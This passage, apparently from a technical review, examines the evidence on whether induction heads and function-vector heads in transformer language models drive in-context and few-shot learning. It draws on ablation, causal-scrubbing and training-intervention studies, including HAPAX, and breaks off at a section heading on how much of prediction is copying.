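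The first argument is that induction heads formed as the token-loss difference grew. In every model with more than one layer, both changes happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. (A loss 0.4 lower corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high.) Over 75% of the final difference appeared in this window. One-layer models developed no induction heads and showed no such rise.

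On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models also got better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". A copying rule would cause this mistake, so it is better evidence than the timing alone, although it comes from a single passage.

The timing could still have another cause. At this point in training, a model may be learning to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so two changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

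### Letting one-layer models match the previous token

For the second argument, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

```
new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)
```

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If s is 0, the key at "ley" is the key for "urs", so a head at the second "urs" can find "ley" in one step, without a previous-token head.

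If induction drives the jump in in-context learning, the new keys should produce the jump in one-layer models and might make it come sooner in deeper ones. One-layer models with these keys did acquire the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

This intervention on training is the kind of evidence Saphra asks for, but it makes a structure easier to learn. Testing whether models need the structure would require preventing it from forming. The new keys could also help with anything else that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The experiment shows that access to the previous token is enough to produce the jump in a one-layer model, but it doesn't rule out other ways of producing the jump in a 40-layer model.

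### Ablating heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues then zeroed one head at a time in the small models at many checkpoints, performing more than 50,000 ablations. In their main analysis, they kept later heads' attention patterns as they were in the intact model. Ablating a head therefore removed what it contributed to later heads' outputs, but not its influence on where those heads attended. This method misses a previous-token head's contribution to copying, which is to guide the induction head's attention.

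In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference, from the start of the jump to the end of training. Ablating an induction head also shifted the losses on individual tokens in the opposite direction to their shift during the jump, as though it had partly undone that stage of training. There would be little reason to expect such a specific result if the ablation had merely disrupted a network that had become entangled with a useless head.

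Surprisingly, ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Ablating a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise these losses to 3.6 and 3.0. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference has grown to 0.6 because the model can use induction to predict some of the late tokens it previously predicted in other ways. Olsson and colleagues give roughly this explanation. A higher token-loss difference can therefore be a sign of a worse model, so an effect on this measure isn't necessarily an effect on performance.

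The evidence is weaker for small models with MLPs, where in-context learning can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. Ablating one head at a time can miss the effect of heads that perform the same function. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the large models because the compute required grows faster than model size. They acknowledge that other mechanisms combining several layers might matter more than induction in these models. Whether induction heads explain few-shot accuracy in large models is a separate question.

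### How well the simple account fits

The evidence so far suggests that small models use their induction heads, but not that the heads work exactly as the two-step account describes. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested that account.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported a first test in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer attention-only models, he replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token of the text, avoided about 65%. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row, so that "D" and "urs" both count, avoided another 10%.

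Redwood later used a more demanding method called causal scrubbing. The researcher states a hypothesis about which information a component relies on, then replaces all its other inputs with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

The test used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. It covered only predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because repetition helps predict what comes after them. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated text. This increase of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and each hypothesis is scored by how much of it the scrubbed model recovers.

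The simple account makes three claims. The induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head wrote, and the content it copies only on the token it attends to. Tested separately, these recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss. Tested together they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Redwood then added details one at a time:

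| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads behave as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |
| The previous-token head attends differently around a few common tokens, such as quotation marks and "a" | 89% |

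All the percentages are shares of what the two heads contribute, so the low first figure does not mean that the model gets only 35% of its copying from induction heads. The simple account is wrong about where the heads' inputs come from. The heads match on more context than a single token, which makes sense in real text, where "D" followed by "urs" is a much better sign of "Dursley" than "urs" alone.

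Part of the shortfall also comes from how the test treats attention. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer this has the same effect as attending to the current token, since all copies start from the same vector. But when the researchers take the attention pattern from another text, the heads attend to positions that hold unrelated words. Correcting for this raised the score from 76% to 86% without giving the induction heads any new source of information.

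The two-step account is therefore a good first approximation to a real mechanism. It left out a good deal, but each correction extended it rather than replacing it, so Saphra's worry about appealing causal stories is only partly justified here.

### Many heads doing the same work

Even small models often learn more induction heads than they seem to need. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied why, using a two-layer attention-only model and an artificial task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model must give that character's label, so the correct answer to "A 0 B 1 A" is "0". Labels are random in every sequence, so the model can succeed only by finding the earlier match and copying the label that followed it.

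The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had seen, which gave 50% accuracy. It then improved abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree.

When Singh and colleagues removed all the second-layer heads except the strongest, accuracy was still about 98%, and the other seven heads did equally well without it. Removing one head at a time makes each seem unimportant, because removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only a point or two and removing any one of the others made almost no difference.

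Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. Suppose the strongest head gives the right label a lead of 3 in the logits and the other seven together add another 3. Removing either the strongest head or the other seven cuts the lead from 6 to 3, but the right label still comes first, so accuracy barely changes. The remaining heads don't have to do anything new to make up for the loss. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who rely only on removing components can wrongly dismiss heads like these.

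To test whether the model needed several heads to learn, they also retrained it eight times from the same initial weights, each time with only one second-layer head active throughout. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, but the abrupt improvement came later than with all eight. So no particular head was needed for learning, and the extra heads mainly made it faster. The extra heads aren't quite by-products, since they help during training and still contribute to the output afterwards, but most of them are unnecessary for the final accuracy.

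Singh and colleagues also found overlap among the three previous-token heads in the first layer. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads well enough to perform above chance.

In the same model, the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output is closer to a leftover from earlier in training. It reduced the loss early on, but by the end of training, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. It had been part of an earlier strategy that the induction circuit made unnecessary, though the heads themselves remained useful as inputs to that circuit.

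### Single heads in open models

This task is artificial, and heads in a model trained on real text have many other functions. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) examined eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The strongest induction head in each had a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a typical random head.

Saldaña Ulloa zeroed this head and, for comparison, each of 24 random heads, and measured the damage to performance on a synthetic copying task. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, zeroing the induction head did significantly more damage. The *p*-value was 0.04 in all three, the lowest possible in a comparison with 24 heads, so it is little guide to the size of the difference. The effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the random-head average in OPT-125M but only 2.1 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models,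 it was weak or statistically insignificant.

Zeroing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage as zeroing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction circuits contribute causally to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

The MLP result is hard to interpret. An MLP works on each position separately, so it can't look up an earlier occurrence of a token by itself. It might process the induction head's output or prepare information that later layers use. It might also do unrelated work that is necessary for the model to predict anything properly. Zeroing a whole MLP also disrupts the model much more than zeroing one head.

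For the head, at least one experiment tested whether the damage was specific. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much better Pythia-160M predicted real words than impossible letter strings. Zeroing the top induction head left this gap at 101% of its original size. The ablation damaged copying but not the model's knowledge of spelling, which makes it less likely that the head matters only because the rest of the network has adapted to its presence.

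The results in GPT-2 are probably weak because several heads contribute to the same behavior, as an informal experiment on GPT-2 small suggests. Ablating a single induction head usually had no clear effect on how repetitive the model's writing was. Ablating the six strongest together made it much more repetitive, while ablating other heads had almost no effect. It is unclear why removing heads that copy would increase repetition, but these heads evidently influence the text, and ablating them one at a time would have missed that influence.

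### Copying by another route

A larger model can still copy some kinds of text after many of its induction heads are removed. Feucht and colleagues had models with about 7 or 8 billion weights repeat lists of ten items, then mean-ablated the heads that contribute most to copying single tokens. Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it copied lists of English words as well as before. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

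Feucht and colleagues explain this with a second kind of head, called a concept induction head. While an ordinary induction head attends to the next token, a concept induction head attends to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word, and carries that meaning forward. Ablating these heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but left both kinds of copying intact. A model can therefore copy "windowpane" either token by token or as a whole word, but it can copy a random string only token by token, because the string has no meaning to carry.

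The second route can lose the exact wording of longer passages. With 32 induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it had previously repeated word for word. It kept most of the meaning but dropped a phrase and reordered others. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a more compact version of the same operation.

This is strong evidence that induction heads are not epiphenomenal. As a group, they are in use whenever these models reproduce exact wording. Nothing else in the models seems able to replace them for random tokens, but the models have a substitute for familiar words. Induction heads may not be a good way to copy random tokens over long distances. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half of random 2,048-token sequences, worse than the 10.8 it would get by assigning every token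 equal probability. The version with a built-in copying head did not have this problem.

Whether a model can do without any one induction head depends on how many it has. Scherlis often found only one in Redwood's two-layer models, and a model with only one may have no other way to copy an arbitrary token. Singh and colleagues' model had eight, and removing even the strongest had little effect. Feucht and colleagues had to remove dozens before Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase.

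## Induction heads and few-shot learning in larger models

Induction heads are suited to repeating text exactly, which is often not enough to answer a few-shot prompt. An induction head can copy what followed the colons in "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", but neither city is the right answer for "Egypt:". It could help more if the answers were labels such as "positive" and "negative", because the right label would probably already be in the prompt. Even then, the head would have to attend to the right label more than to the wrong one.

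Two studies ablated induction heads in models with billions of weights to measure how much few-shot accuracy depends on them. One concluded that the heads are essential, and the other concluded that they hardly matter.

### Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% (about 10 and 23 heads), then the top 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

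Their abstract tasks use the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", so a model can learn what the labels mean only from the prompt. In three tasks, Foo marks strings of letters with a particular pattern and Bar marks random strings. In the others, Foo marks pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) and Bar marks pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). A harder version has four kinds of pair and four labels. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B:

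| Task and number of examples | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, "X H X H" (10) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion, "V D D D" (10) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding, "X B V B X" (10) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two labels (10) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
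| Word pairs, four labels (20) | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Guessing would score 50% with two labels and 25% with four. Removing about 10 heads lowered accuracy by up to 31.6 points, and removing about 30 brought it close to the guessing level on the letter tasks. The effects were mostly smaller in InternLM2-20B, where removing the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on repetition from 88.1% to 73.4%.

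On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much the examples helped by subtracting accuracy with no examples from accuracy with ten. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On a sentiment test, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones. When the researchers replaced the usual labels with Foo and Bar, performance fell by around 20% on the three tasks Llama-3-8B could still do.

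They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to the tokens that induction would select, such as the labels after earlier colons. Doing this to the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on repetition to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing them. Most of what these heads contribute to the task therefore depends on their attention to such tokens. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the top 3% lowered accuracy on repetition to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% for removal. Blocking may do more damage there because a blocked head still has to attend somewhere and so writes information from irrelevant positions, while a mean-ablated head writes a fairly harmless average.

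### Heads that encode the task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, another possible cause of few-shot learning. A function vector encodes a task. For example, adding the vector for "name the capital" to the residual stream can make a model complete "Egypt:" with "Cairo" even if the prompt has no useful examples. Researchers build a function vector by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads, called function-vector heads.

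Yin and Steinhardt's induction score is essentially the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 repeated sequences of 50 random tokens. They computed the function-vector score as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing. The right answer to the final question becomes less likely.
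3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

```
function-vector score = p(right answer, with the head's output replaced)
                      − p(right answer, without the replacement)
```

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.14, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. The final score is an average over prompts and tasks.

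The function-vector score uses activation patching to measure a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. This gives function-vector heads an advantage in a comparison based on few-shot accuracy, because they were selected for their effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt limited this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others.

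The study scored attention heads in 12 models, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, on induction and function vectors, and took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still correlated: in most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads were similarly high for function vectors. Many function-vector heads had been strong induction heads early in training.

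### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in order of their scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads became more similar, possibly because the two sets shared more heads.

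They therefore repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads, they kept any that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed the next-best induction heads instead. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise kept any that were in the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. This gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects.

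They then measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary texts, again with exclusion, and found the reverse. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

### Why the measure changes the verdict

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three newer designs with up to 3 billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot answers more than removing induction heads did, while the opposite was true for the token-loss difference.

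They also measured the damage at each position in a text, after removing 9% of the heads. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by an amount that largely levelled off after the early tokens. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing, presumably because a longer text offers more to copy. Invented numbers show how this affects the token-loss difference:

| Model | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
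|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.8 | 0.25 |

Removing the function-vector heads increases this model's loss at both positions more than removing the induction heads does, but it doesn't change the token-loss difference. In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary 3-billion-weight model, removing the function-vector heads also increases the loss more, even late in the text, but removing the induction heads changes the token-loss difference more.

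The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. In Kapl and colleagues' models, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference shrank, because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones. Induction heads could therefore account for "in-context learning" as measured by the token-loss difference but not as measured by few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues' ablations support the claim about the token-loss difference in small models, and Yin and Steinhardt's results do not contradict them.

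The importance of induction heads also depends on the architecture. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, with exclusion, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the model first grew.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested accuracy on few-shot prompts, however, so the choice of measure can't explain why their results differ from Yin and Steinhardt's. The results differ either because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads or because they used different tasks.

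### Does exclusion isolate induction?

Exclusion spares few of the strongest induction heads, which limits the risk that it misleads by sparing those that contribute most to performance. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 15% overlap spares about three strong induction heads. In the seven models with no overlap, exclusion spares none. Exclusion makes a larger difference when researchers remove 10% or 20% of the heads, because these sets include heads with the moderately high induction scores typical of function-vector heads.

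A more serious problem is that a head could get a high function-vector score by copying. On prompts about capitals, an induction head at the last colon copies capitals from the examples. Its average output over many prompts would blend many capitals, which might raise the model's scores for capitals in general, including "Cairo". Exclusion would then treat this head as a function-vector head and spare it, even though it works by induction.

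*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) provides evidence that makes this plausible. It distinguishes heads that recognise the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that favour the correct one. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognising the possible answers, but only around the top 50% for favouring the correct one. Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that this is why the outputs of induction heads can serve as function vectors. If so, "induction head" and "function-vector head" partly describe the same work, and exclusion assigns all the shared work to function vectors.

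The reverse comparison provides stronger evidence. When Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads but spared the strongest induction heads, few-shot performance still fell sharply. Large models therefore rely on heads that are not among the best at matching repeated random tokens.

The evidence that the remaining induction heads contribute nothing is weaker. Yin and Steinhardt compared removing them with removing randomly sampled heads, and a random sample can include function-vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a random 10% would include about two of the top 20 function-vector heads. If removing those two causes much of the damage, induction heads whose removal does only as much damage may still be more useful than a typical head. A fairer control would also exclude function-vector heads from the random sample.

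Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide individual effects that cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate function-vector heads in three models with between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. Some of the heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In the smallest model, on one of two tasks, zeroing the supporting heads lowered the right answer's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and zeroing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups together had almost no effect. The model's accuracy was barely better than guessing before ablation, at 54.6%, and zeroing only the suppressing heads raised it to 61.4%. Although Wang tested function-vector heads, the result shows why the small effect of removing many induction heads together does not imply that each head has a small effect.

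Yin and Steinhardt's experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary induction heads are not the main source of few-shot accuracy on the tasks tested, but weaker evidence that they contribute nothing. If an experiment does not exclude function-vector heads from the heads it removes, the loss of function-vector heads may explain a fall in few-shot accuracy. This caveat applies to the results of Crosbie and Shutova and of Sabry and Belz.

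### When the prompt contains the answer

Overlap between the two kinds of head probably doesn't explain all the damage that Crosbie and Shutova found. They removed only the top 1% and 3% of heads, where Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap, although Yin and Steinhardt didn't test Llama-3-8B. The choice of tasks may also explain some of the damage. Every answer in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks is a label that usually appears several times in the prompt, always after a colon. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include translating words into German and naming the country where a park is, and the answers to these often don't appear in the examples.

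Crosbie and Shutova scored a model by which permitted label it gave the highest probability, so a head that only helped it find the labels, raising "Foo" and "Bar" equally, would not affect accuracy. Some of the heads they removed must have helped the model choose between labels. In one prompt, the strongest induction head in Llama-3-8B attended from the last colon mainly to earlier labels, particularly the correct one. From the end of "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits. This looks like induction that matches by category rather than by token.

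But the blocking experiment doesn't establish that these heads work by copying, because function-vector heads may depend on the same information. In Wang's models, the heads that supported the right answer gave 34–52% of their attention to the labels in the examples. Blocking a head's attention to the labels would disable the head whether it copies the labels or uses them to infer the task.

The result is clearer when the few-shot task is itself copying. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 14 letters, each list followed by its copy, and then a new list to reproduce. They measured how often each letter that a model recalled was followed by the next one in the list. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this fell from 0.98 to 0.28 after they removed 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 after they removed 50 other heads.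 The comparison is noisy, however. With 100 heads removed, the score was 0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for other heads, so removing that many heads of either kind disrupts the model. In the version without chat training, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast, reports that removing the three strongest induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved its performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding, the kinds of letter pattern on which Crosbie and Shutova found large drops. The experiment removed only about 0.3% of the model's heads, and it did so by setting their attention to zero rather than replacing their outputs with averages. Still, the conflicting results suggest that the effect of removing a few induction heads depends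 on the model and the method.

### Matching contexts, meanings and roles

The simplest account of induction, in which a head matches one token and copies the next, can't explain how the head chooses between two tokens that have both followed the current one. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, using sequences built from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so the model has to identify the current chunk to predict correctly.

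In Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers learned during the prompt to attend to the token from the right kind of chunk. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing and severely impaired the one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did little harm.

The induction heads rely on earlier heads that Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, whose outputs indicate whether the current chunk is the same as the last. When they removed one of these from the 1.5-billion-weight model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right kind of chunk. Heads that the usual score identifies as induction heads can therefore do more than literal copying, at least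 when the answer is somewhere in the prompt.

Feucht and colleagues argue that concept induction heads, which copy meanings, may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning than heads that copy tokens.

The most abstract case comes from Llama-3-70B. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave it two examples of a rule such as ABA, in which the first and third tokens are the same, and a third example to complete. The tokens were arbitrary and differed between examples, so copying an earlier answer would fail. The model was right 95% of the time. According to their account, it solves the task in three stages:

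1. Symbol abstraction heads replace each token with its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, based on the earlier examples.
3. Retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the current example.

Removing the heads of any one type, starting with the most important, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least important heads in the same layers reduced it to zero only once almost all of the model's heads were gone.

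Across the model's heads, the score for symbolic induction correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but at 0.82 with the function-vector score. The second figure may be somewhat inflated, because Yang, Campbell and colleagues computed both scores on the same two rules. Still, it suggests that some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt contrast with induction heads perform induction on roles instead of tokens. If "induction" includes this, few-shot learning in large models may depend on it heavily. If the term covers only matching and copying tokens, the definition behind the prefix-matching score, then few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads whenever the answer isn't in the prompt.

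## Training a model with little incentive to copy

Induction heads could matter for few-shot learning even if finished models hardly use them for it. They form early in training, and the function-vector heads that matter more later might develop out of them, or might not form without them. Ablating a finished model can't test this hypothesis, so researchers have followed heads through training and changed what the training rewards.

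### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time the induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually.

Many of the strong function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, they scored about as high for induction as the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

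They offer two conjectures. One is that induction helps models develop a better mechanism, which then replaces it in some heads. The other is that these heads combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall because their attention serves several purposes. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second fits poorly with the ablations, because removing function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads still did a lot of damage.

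The lack of function-vector heads turning into induction heads is weaker evidence than it seems. Function-vector heads appear about 15,000 steps after induction heads, so hardly any head had the chance to be a function-vector head first. A head's history also doesn't show whether it had to start as an induction head. An induction head may be a convenient starting point because it already looks up earlier tokens, but training might have used another head if that one had not been available. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads.

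### Why suppressing the heads directly failed

Şahin and colleagues tried two ways to suppress prefix-matching attention during training. They first added a penalty for it to the loss, much as Chen and colleagues had done for grammatical attention in BERT. When they applied the penalty to the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random tokens by attending to a position next to the usual one. They also reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. A model with 160 million weights then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

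As long as copying lowers the loss, training tends to produce a model that copies, with or without the attention pattern that defines an induction head. Şahin and colleagues therefore changed how much copying lowers the loss.

### Ignoring the tokens that a model could copy

Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but training ignores its errors on any token that completes a repeated pair:

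```
ignore the loss at position j if, for some earlier position i,
(token i − 1, token i) = (token j − 1, token j)
```

In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with one token per word, the second "cat" follows "the", as the first one did, so its loss doesn't count. Every other loss counts, including those on the second and third "the", which follow different words ("saw" and "and"). The model still reads the second "cat" and can use it to predict "ran".

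Because this rule drops the loss only where copying would have been right, training still penalizes copying where it would have been wrong. For example, after the second "the", an induction head would promote "cat", but the next word is "dog", so the loss there counts. Training therefore discourages copying, which affects several of the results.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models, each with 1 billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens. They also trained a control model for the first 5,000 steps, ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

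At step 5,000, when continuing a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. Excluding a random third of tokens from the loss, as in the control, therefore makes almost no difference to copying, which depends on which tokens are excluded. At the end of training (step 19,900), the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000, so the HAPAX model probably regained some ability to copy.

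In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the HAPAX model, only one head reached that score, and it took about 1,800 steps. The HAPAX model also copies less than its scores suggest. Of its ten highest-scoring heads, six lowered the probability of the right token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Some heads match prefixes even when training discourages copying. Şahin and colleagues suggest that this happens because information about the previous token is useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and some later heads happen to respond to it. To test this, they took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and patched it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among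 the strongest prefix-matching heads later in training. So a slight tendency to match prefixes can be a by-product of the initial weights, though it is far weaker than the tendency ordinary training produces.

### Few-shot learning with less copying

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks with five examples each. In these tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the question. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, so the researchers also ran a version that excluded the right answer from the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

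| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Questions about whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
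| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard version, the two models did about equally well. The HAPAX model was significantly better on 13 tasks and significantly worse on nine. When the examples did not include the answer, it was better on 26 tasks and worse on two.

The HAPAX model's lead in the second version is partly an artefact. When the only labels are "positive" and "negative", leaving out the right label means that all five examples show the wrong one, so a model that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage even if it can't classify sentiment. Results from a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, suggest that this happened. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7% on sentiment when the right label was missing from the examples but only 28.8% when it could appear. A model that had just classified the sentiment would not do so much worse in the easier version.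 The ordinary model had the opposite bias, scoring 20.6% and 61.9% respectively.

Better evidence comes from tasks with so many possible answers that keeping the right one out changes little. On these tasks, the smaller HAPAX model often did better than the ordinary one, scoring 78.2% against 55.3% on past tenses, 76.6% against 63.9% on plurals and 42.3% against 29.6% on capitals (in the standard version). It did worse at capitalising a whole word (59.0% against 78.2%), perhaps because the answer is nearly a copy of the question.

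The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, and ablating them still lowered few-shot accuracy. This experiment is close to the test Yin and Steinhardt proposed, and its result is evidence against the idea that function-vector heads need many induction heads to develop from.

The timing counts against the developmental hypothesis too. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of 1-billion-weight models with other random seeds. When the right answer was missing from the examples, both the ordinary and the HAPAX models scored below 3% until about step 3,000 and then improved together. In the ordinary models, the token-loss difference had already peaked by step 1,600. Induction therefore came before the improvement in these models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the HAPAX models started to improve at the same point without induction suddenly appearing.

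The ordinary model may still rely on part of the induction circuit after training. Ablating its two strongest previous-token heads reduced few-shot accuracy to nearly zero, while the same ablation did less damage in the HAPAX model.

### How much of prediction is copying?

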